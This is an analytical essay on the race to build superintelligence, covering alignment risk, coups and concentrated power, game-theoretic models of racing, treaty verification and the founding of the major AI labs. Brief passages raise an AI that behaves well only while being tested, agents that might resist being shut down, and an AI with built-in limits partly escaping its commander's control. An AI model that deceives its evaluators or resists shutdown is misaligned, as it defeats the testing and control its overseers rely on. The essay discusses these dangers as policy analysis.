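Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the risk is close to 100% for everyone. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, but a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They add that the operators at Chernobyl ignored a safety manual for a reactor that physicists understood, whereas AI developers have no such manual. If they are right, a careful democracy would be about as likely to fail as a reckless dictatorship.

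Other researchers think alignment, the task of getting AI to act as its developers or users intend, is manageable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2023 OpenAI planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people supervise AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show why the builder's care might matter. At any time, a developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of capability, which Carlsmith calls its safety range. Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the developer's most capable system is to the limit. When that system gets too close, the developer has to stop building more capable ones to stay safe, and some developers are more willing to stop than others.

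Yudkowsky and Soares could object that Carlsmith's model relies on tests that reveal the limit before anyone crosses it. Even the most careful developer would miss the limit if a system behaved well only while people were testing it. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in shows that developers can learn from today's failures, but the agents involved did not try to stop OpenAI from shutting them down for good.

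A developer's care matters most if alignment is moderately hard. If alignment were easy, careless developers would usually succeed too, and if it were nearly impossible, even careful ones would usually fail. If it is moderately hard, a careful developer could do much better than a careless one, but largely because it took longer. A state that rushes to win therefore gives up much of the advantage that was supposed to make it the right winner.

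The stronger claim, that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, counts against one country racing only if the world could stop. If someone else were certain to build it and everyone would die either way, the country would lose little by racing. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the world could stop, and they think the main obstacle is that leaders do not yet see the danger.

### Power at home

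If the system stays under human control, a few people will give it orders. They might run a company, a government project or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give these people the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and make a coup much easier. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the head of a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, refuses to hand over the system. The president could send the army, but the system would defeat it, and Congress would have even less power to intervene.

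Katzke and Futerman draw here on a 2024 essay by the political theorist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that republics exist to protect people from two dangers, violence when nobody rules and oppression when a ruler is unchecked. They do this by dividing power so that each part can restrain the others. Katzke and Futerman conclude that perhaps no division of power could restrain a superintelligence, in which case the best a country could hope for is an enlightened despot. Aschenbrenner wants America to win so that it can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", but the framers designed the Constitution to prevent despotism.

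Would-be dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *Liberty by Design* observes that institutions often avoid crimes because employees might refuse or tell the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. An automated army would remove that protection. In the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, one article warns that AI surveillance will help autocrats root out officials who leak or stall. Another replies that a regime's enforcers can still shirk or defect, because a regime that detects disobedience still has to punish it. Both could be right for now, but the possibility that enforcers will disobey protects people only until machines can do the enforcing.

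A reader who commented on *By Strong Default* thought a messy struggle was more likely than a dictatorship. He pointed out that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not govern them. Those wars show that force alone doesn't produce a stable government, but they are weaker evidence about a ruler who, unlike the United States, wouldn't depend on human soldiers and local allies.

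Aschenbrenner, who defends a national project, argues that if superintelligence is coming, a government with courts, a legislature and a tested chain of command is a safer owner than the head of a start-up. Two of OpenAI's founders worried about private control as early as 2017, when Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk to reject a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to" (Reason, 2026). Government control would deal with that problem, but it would add to the power of the president, who already commands the army.

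The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made this a practical question. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

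On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI. It also requires that no supplier be able to disable a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Its safeguards make commanders responsible for how they use AI, forbid unlawful domestic surveillance and spread the work among several companies.

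Both sides of the dispute had a reasonable fear. A company that could switch off an army's AI would have power that nobody elected it to hold. But Anthropic's refusal was one of the few checks from outside the executive branch. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law, since the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful. Horowitz adds that accountability rules work only if the people enforcing them respect checks and balances.

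An AI that obeys every order gives its commander unlimited power, so another safeguard would be to build the limits into the AI. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers who refuse illegal orders. *By Strong Default* points out that the AI would also have to resist later attempts to change those limits, so a mistake in them could become permanent. This safeguard makes the problem of control harder, because an AI that can refuse orders has partly escaped its commander's control.

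Governments could instead keep AI in many hands. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that this is a way to compete, because America can beat China at the frontier but "what it cannot do is beat China at centralization". Some capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen, are too dangerous to spread widely. Sharing the rest would still make a decisive lead harder to keep, because whatever reaches many Americans will soon reach China.

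Forethought's analysis finds that America on its own would struggle to stop its technology from spreading, because its companies want to sell it and many of its citizens would object to withholding it. A small group that had seized power could prevent the spread more easily. So the gradual route to dominance, which avoids some of the risk of losing control, may be easiest for a country that has already lost its democracy.

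Much of this danger would remain if the world reached superintelligence slowly and by agreement, since somebody would still have to command it. Racing makes the danger worse because courts, legislatures and voters need time and information, and a project trying to stay ahead has reason to deny them both of these. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to end American democracy could still prefer to risk racing. But then the argument for racing is that an American ruler would be better than a Chinese one, which is a much weaker claim than that racing would save democracy.

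### Would the winner dominate?

The winner might also gain less power over other countries than it expected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing imagine a threshold level at which an AI would dominate every AI below it, even one just a level behind. They suggest that dominance may instead depend on how far ahead an AI is. For example, an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. If so, a country could reach every level first without ever dominating its rivals.

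A large lead is hard to gain, because advances spread to rivals and armies still have to build whatever AI invents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite research suggesting that each further advance at the frontier takes more resources than the last. An intelligence explosion might overcome these obstacles, but dominance requires some person or government to remain in control of the AI, and an explosion makes that less likely.

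Nuclear weapons would also limit what the winner could gain, if Fearon is right that they would still deter. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might help to find submarines, the hardest targets, by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of their wakes. But it would have to find all the submarines at the same time, because a single missed one could carry as many as 200 warheads.

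A small chance of missing each submarine adds up. If an AI had a 95% chance of finding each of six submarines, and the searches were independent, it would find all six only about 74% of the time. The summary of the episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a 95% effective first strike, which would leave 30 warheads out of 600, roughly the number China has. Few presidents would accept that risk, or trust an AI's assurance that it had found every weapon.

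Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure that deterrence would survive very fast progress. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. But such a lead would most likely come from the rapid progress that makes a superintelligence hardest to control.

Doubts that the winner would dominate weaken the case for racing, but they also weaken much of the case against it. A country that lost the race would not be subjugated if the winner could not dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept in a note that coming second would then lose "much of its anticipated horror". Rivals would have less reason to start a war, and slower progress would give developers more time to secure control. A critic therefore can't combine these doubts with Katzke and Futerman's warnings and give both full weight,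 because the warnings assume that the winner would dominate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs only partly reflect these doubts. They lower the score of a state that races alone from 4 to 3, but leave the score of the state that held back at 0. That second score should rise, because the state that held back is no longer at the winner's mercy. Correcting this would strengthen their argument, since it makes holding back less risky.

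A critic can still argue against racing whether or not a lead would be decisive. If it would be, racing for it is extremely dangerous, and if it would not be, a country can get most of the benefits by staying close behind. The argument works well against a government that wants to dominate, but less well against one that wants new medicines and economic growth a few years sooner.

Even if the winner would gain less than expected, the danger may not fall by as much. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but worry that fear of one could lead to a preventive war. Foreign governments also may not distinguish an American company from the American state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took the victory as a sign of American state power.

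### Racing only to keep up

Many supporters of racing would say they only want to avoid falling behind, not to dominate anyone. This is a better aim, because a government that holds it doesn't need a decisive lead, and so doesn't need an intelligence explosion or a way to disarm China. It can also compete in other ways. Researchers at RAND describe the rivalry as five separate races, including those to reach AGI, adopt AI across the economy and manage its risks. The resilience strategy that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also serve this aim. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that AI able to replace human workers could bring a large economic advantage without becoming any more capable.

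But aiming only to keep up does not make the system easier to control. A country that insists on keeping up has to match the leader's pace, so if the leader is reckless, it must be reckless too or give up the aim. Two cautious countries can also push each other to speed up, even if neither wants to win. Suppose each can judge the other's progress only to within six months. To be sure of not being behind, each has to appear six months ahead by its own estimate.

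Keeping level with China doesn't protect democracy at home either. A superintelligence no better than China's would still be far more powerful than Congress, the courts or an unarmed public. Protecting democracy depends on how many people share control of it. A government that doesn't need a long lead can at least be more open, with several companies, outside inspectors and public debate, because a leak would do it less harm.

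Rivals may also doubt that the aim is modest. Patell and Guest explain that a state planning to dominate would have good reason to pretend otherwise until it was strong enough. Even an honest government might change its mind, or lose an election to someone less restrained, once domination became possible. They suggest building restraint into the AI, much as Delaney proposes, and changing the rules on who can use it and who can start a war. Such measures would probably not be enough if rivals were certain that America could soon crush them. But rivals will be unsure, so the measures only have to make war look like a worse risk than waiting, until the rivals can catch up.

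The modest aim avoids the problem of dominance and could make the other two problems easier to manage if the leading country is willing to go slowly. But a government that just wants to keep up has no reason to race while it is ahead. If the United States is ahead, as most supporters of racing believe, this aim gives it a reason only to watch China closely and be ready to respond.

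## When racing is rational: the game models compared

Even a government that only wants to keep up has to guess what its rivals will do, and its best choice may depend on that guess. Game theory studies such choices. Its central idea is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If two states are racing and neither would gain by stopping alone, the race is an equilibrium, even if both wish it had never started.

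Since 2024, researchers have built several game models of the race to superintelligence. In most of them, fear of a catastrophe could lead both sides to hold back, but in one it makes no difference how terrible the catastrophe would be. The algebra is simple in every case, so the disagreement has to come from the assumptions.

### Two kinds of dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and an armed state can take 2 from an unarmed one. If both states build them, neither can take anything. Each cell below lists state A's payoff first, then state B's.

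| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. So A builds no matter what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up at −1 when they could have had 0 if both had held back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

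Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their model, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, so it matches the text only if the column player's payoff is listed first. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma.

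This game has two equilibria. If A expects B to hold back, A holds back too, because that gives it 10 rather than the 2 it would get by racing. If A expects B to race, A races, because that gives it 1 rather than 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). A therefore does better on average by holding back if t is above 1/9, which takes very little trust.

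That figure is low because Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone at 2 out of 10. They expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. If racing alone were rated 9 and nothing else changed, A would hold back only if it thought B was more likely than not to hold back too.

Their own example shows how much the decision depends on such numbers. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that puts its survival first regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build, a threshold far from 1 in 9.

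Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a state may not hold back even if building superintelligence threatens all of humanity. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the other dangers. If building also carried a separate 15% risk of war or dictatorship, the total risk would be 23.5%, and waiting would be safer. They argue that these dangers are large but do not estimate them, so they have shown only that the race could easily be a trust dilemma.

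### How likely and how bad

The LessWrong post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. But on the view of AI he was criticising, "Making it and “firing” it are the same action", so a state that has held back cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

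To test this, the post sets the value of a world without superintelligence at 0. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good. If the winner loses control with probability q, racing against a rival that holds back is worth

(1 − q) − kq,

which is negative when q is above 1/(1 + k). If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50%, as Ash said. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Above that level the game is a trust dilemma.

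The post points out that some of those running the race accept numbers in this range. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But when the risk is just above the threshold, an agreement is possible only if each state is almost certain that the other will hold back. Under the post's payoffs, a state should hold back if its trust in the other is above (1 − q)/(kq), where q is the risk of disaster and k is how many times as bad a disaster is as winning is good. If k is 9, the trust required is about 90% at a risk of 11%, and about 44% at a risk of 20%.

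Fear of losing also raises the amount of trust a state needs. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, the 44% would become 55%. The post correctly observes that this fear never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rival holds back cannot lose the race. So even if Aschenbrenner is right about what a Chinese victory would mean, an agreement is not ruled out, but the United States would need better evidence that China was keeping it.

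Leaders may also value winning differently than their countries do. One reader of the post noted that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age has a personal reason to hurry. For him, a disaster may be less than nine times as bad as winning is good.

### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which one state can be ahead. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing makes a state's system completely safe but slows its development. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts.

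When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead, Δ, just as it does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with 1/σ in place of their decisiveness m. Luck therefore matters more when σ is larger. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins.

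Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of winning. C can be any size in this model, whereas in the older model of safety effort by Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe could be no worse than the worst kind of defeat.

Let p be a state's own chance of winning if both make the same choice, s the safety of a racing state (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ the advantage it gets from racing. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

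C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause anyway when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with σ at 0.1, each will join a mutual pause if the harm from a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the value of winning, but will pause alone only if the harm is about 8.9 times that value. The gap is wide because pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the reckless rival will probably win.

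Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. Trust is the trust dilemma, where both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows the values of C that produce each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
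|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A leader with a 73% chance of winning will join a pause even if C is as low as 0.4, because it will probably win anyway. The follower will join only if C is at least 2.8, since it would probably lose a contest in which both are careful. So a modest lead makes an agreement harder to reach, because the follower is less willing to join. With a bigger lead, the leader can pause even if the follower does not, which is what Aschenbrenner hopes America will do. But unless C is above 3.6, the follower will use the pause to race.

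Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less or luck matters more. For equal states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

The paper is about a moratorium, but one state still wins when both "pause", so the model fits a slower and safer race better than a ban. Suppose instead that a ban kept superintelligence from being built, that each state valued this at half of what it would get by winning, and that a state that broke the ban would be sure to finish first. Breaking the ban would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so either state would keep to it if C were above about 2.3. The follower would therefore keep to a ban at a lower C than it would need in the slower race (2.3 instead of 2.8), while the leader would need a much higher one (2.3 instead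 of 0.4). A leader might accept strict safety rules and reject a ban, while its rival wanted the opposite.

How much a state likes the world as it is also matters. If a ban were worth 0.9 times as much as a victory, neither side would break it at any value of C, because racing offers at most an 85% chance of a safe win. The United States is already rich and secure, so it has a lot to lose by racing. A state that resented its place in the world would be more tempted to race.

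Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Their evidence of public concern is good, but most of their evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office and made winning the race the aim of American AI policy.

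### When the risk outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler model of two equal countries. Each develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger.

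Despite the report's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, for an average gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16. If each country loses less than 16 from the danger, both accelerate whatever the other does. If each loses more, they are in a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game.

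However large c is, a race remains an equilibrium, because c does not depend on how many countries accelerate. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears the full cost either way, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its chance of coming first. A higher cost does reduce the trust that a country needs before it holds back. The required trust equals the gain from accelerating divided by c. If the gain is 16, a country needs 50% trust when c is 32, but only 10% when c is 160.

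In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike RAND's, a state can make the world slightly safer by pausing alone. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, that small improvement justifies pausing, so both states pause even if they don't trust each other. RAND's assumption that pausing alone doesn't reduce the risk is probably too simple. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss their model's limits, that two reckless projects are more dangerous than one.

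They also consider a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if it earns more than racing during that time, especially while AGI is far off, but in today's market the faster developer probably earns more. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, each country has to stick to one pace, and accelerating alone earns 1 more per round than joint restraint does. In the example above, joint restraint would then be stable only if the loss from the danger exceeded 35, instead of 16. So ordinary profits can keep a race going even when the final prize is not worth the risk.

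*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single-round game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated rounds, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate as the race goes on.

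### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In his model, two states must decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a successful AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each state if it is not, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

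πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D.

The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the AGI's value, V, is 100, it has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster means a loss of 500 and the investment costs 10. The state that deploys first expects to lose 30, and the state that lets its rival go first expects to lose 100, so each tries to go first. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000 instead, the expected losses are 130 and 200, and going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy even though they expect to lose the "suicide region". With a disaster loss of 500, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5. A worse disaster widens the range because it raises the upper limit, above which a state would deploy even without a rival,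 but doesn't change the lower limit, above which rivals race to deploy first.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first reduces the expected loss by 50 when a disaster would mean a loss of 500, and by 100 when it would mean a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this case, a worse potential disaster makes racing more attractive, and if both states think they are the more careful one, both will hurry.

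Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to rush. If the loser received 45% of the value of a successful AGI, a state that went first would gain an extra 8 on average but lose 10, so neither state would rush. But this depends on the winner keeping a promise to share that nobody could enforce, which is the problem that Parfit's stranded driver illustrates. Tan also suggests making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit twice as large as one state's loss from the disaster, which he accepts nobody could pay.

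### What happens if a state waits

Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, and his model has no outcome in which nobody deploys. He explains that the countries in RAND's model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing and each assumes the other will go ahead. This assumption produces his result, because a shared disaster cancels out of the comparison only if the danger is the same whether a state acts or waits.

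Suppose that in Tan's example there is some chance that the rival will also wait, and that nothing bad happens if both do. Deploying still means an expected loss of 30. Waiting means a loss of 100 only if the rival deploys, so waiting is better if the chance that the rival will wait is above 70%. If a disaster costs 1,000, that chance only has to be above 35%. The size of the disaster therefore matters again, and a larger disaster favours waiting.

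| Model | If one state holds back alone | If both hold back | Could fear of catastrophe stop the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | It is at its rival's mercy | Nobody builds superintelligence | Yes, with enough trust |
| Abraham and colleagues | Its rival probably wins, and the danger is as great as in a full race | One of them builds AGI at lower risk | Yes, with enough trust |
| Roussel and colleagues | Its rival probably wins, and the danger falls slightly | One of them builds it safely | Yes, and without trust if C is high enough |
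| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Its rival deploys, and the danger is the same | Not possible in the model | No |

Which assumption is right depends on how close the racers are to superintelligence. A company that delays a training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has just done, lets a rival build superintelligence first only if the rival is within six weeks of it. Governments can delay even longer without losing the race, particularly if China is not yet trying to win it. For now, RAND's model and the trust dilemma fit better than Tan's model, which describes the last stage of the race, when two developers each believe that the other is about to finish. If he is right about that stage, an agreement has to be in place before it begins.

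### What it would take to check

In a trust dilemma, states need a reason to believe each other. Katzke and Futerman distinguish two ways to get one, commitment and verification. A commitment changes the payoffs, for example by making a state that breaks its word look bad. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change them when survival is at stake. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing, without changing the payoffs.

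They say that verification could be far from perfect and still work, which is true if states need as little trust as their table implies. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and that inspectors would catch four out of five secret projects. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises from 50% to 83%. That is enough for a government that needs about an 11% chance of compliance, but not for one that needs 90%, as in their example of a 10% risk against a 20% one. The second government would need inspectors to catch about eight out of nine secret projects.

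*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though the world spends trillions of dollars a year on its armed forces, because the inspections needed to prevent cheating can also make a state easier to attack. For example, an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think this problem is deeper than the usual explanation, that states fear cheating, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

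Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and that failure helped bring about the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

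Coe and Vaynman's model also weakens Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty. If inspectors could see everything relevant and learn nothing else, states could always reach an agreement, however much one of them might gain by cheating. The other side would notice at once and start racing too, so neither would be worse off than if they had been racing all along. An easy breakout therefore doesn't rule out a treaty by itself, but it does mean that inspectors have to look more closely, and so learn more secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a state gains more by cheating. The same reasoning applies to a ban on superintelligence, which is also a limit of zero.

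### Can inspectors recognise a superintelligence project?

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, identifies two features that make a technology hard to control. One is that its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look closely. The other is that the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors see a great deal that is unrelated to the inspection. Unlike missile silos, which have neither feature, biotechnology has both, and this helped the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme.

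Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is like biotechnology and that a treaty covering all AI would fail. But they think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the very largest data centers and recognisable chips, and no economy can depend on it yet because it does not exist. States could also protect their secrets by keeping large training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or train with much less computing power.

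Their argument was stronger in 2024, when they imagined a separate government project, than it is now. The companies that hope to build superintelligence are trying to do so by improving the models they already sell. From outside, a data center training the next commercial model looks the same as one training a superintelligence, and the developers themselves may not know in advance which they are training. A treaty could still limit the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure, but it would restrict a valuable industry as well as a hypothetical weapon.

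In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) concludes that the most advanced computing "sits uneasily between the cases" of silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide, but it may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. Inspectors might ask for records of chip use and network traffic to check whether a training run stayed within a limit, but those records would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

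He considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Each would get warning of the other's large runs without having to stop its own. Even this would appeal only to states that did not expect a small lead to become permanent. The size threshold would also go out of date, because better methods get more out of the same computing power and models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer after training.

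Daley's main worry is that attempts to solve one of these problems make another worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data, so its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access. AI helps inspectors spot a forbidden run, but it also helps them work out secrets from harmless records. Politicians then have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

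One possible solution is hardware that uses cryptography to prove how a developer has used its chips without revealing what it was training. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would hold up against a determined government. Daley wants rival countries to start testing these tools together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, far longer than most AI developers expect to need to reach AGI.

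Better information can also be dangerous if it comes late. Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, Tan expects openness to calm a race while the leader is far ahead. But a follower that learns from inspectors that the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system to beat it. Inspectors also have to find a forbidden training run before it ends. Once a state has trained the model and hidden copies, inspectors can report the breach, but shutting down the data center will not undo it.

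## Companies that joined the race for safety's sake, and attempts to slow it

Treaties and inspections are a job for governments, but so far companies have done most of the racing and made most of the attempts to slow it. Several of these companies exist because their founders feared that someone else would build AGI carelessly.

### How fear of a rival created new rivals

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg already thought AGI dangerous, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong called it his "number 1 risk for this century". Nobody was close to AGI at the time, so the founders were not responding to a reckless competitor. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses.

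The purchase made other people fear Google as a competitor. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the mission should be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Aschenbrenner later made the same argument about China.

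OpenAI made the competition fiercer from its first day. When it launched on 11 December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. Two months later Musk told his co-founders to offer researchers more money, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

OpenAI knew that a race could be dangerous. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival qualified, and people who start a company because they distrust other developers are unlikely to decide that one does.

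Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, before he left to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021 (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that they hoped to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would publish safety methods that others could use, and its good practices would attract employees and customers until competitors had to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

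Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered xAI, now part of SpaceX, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which was to have one product and no commercial distractions. It also planned to improve its systems as fast as possible, provided safety stayed ahead.

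### Did the careful companies speed up the race?

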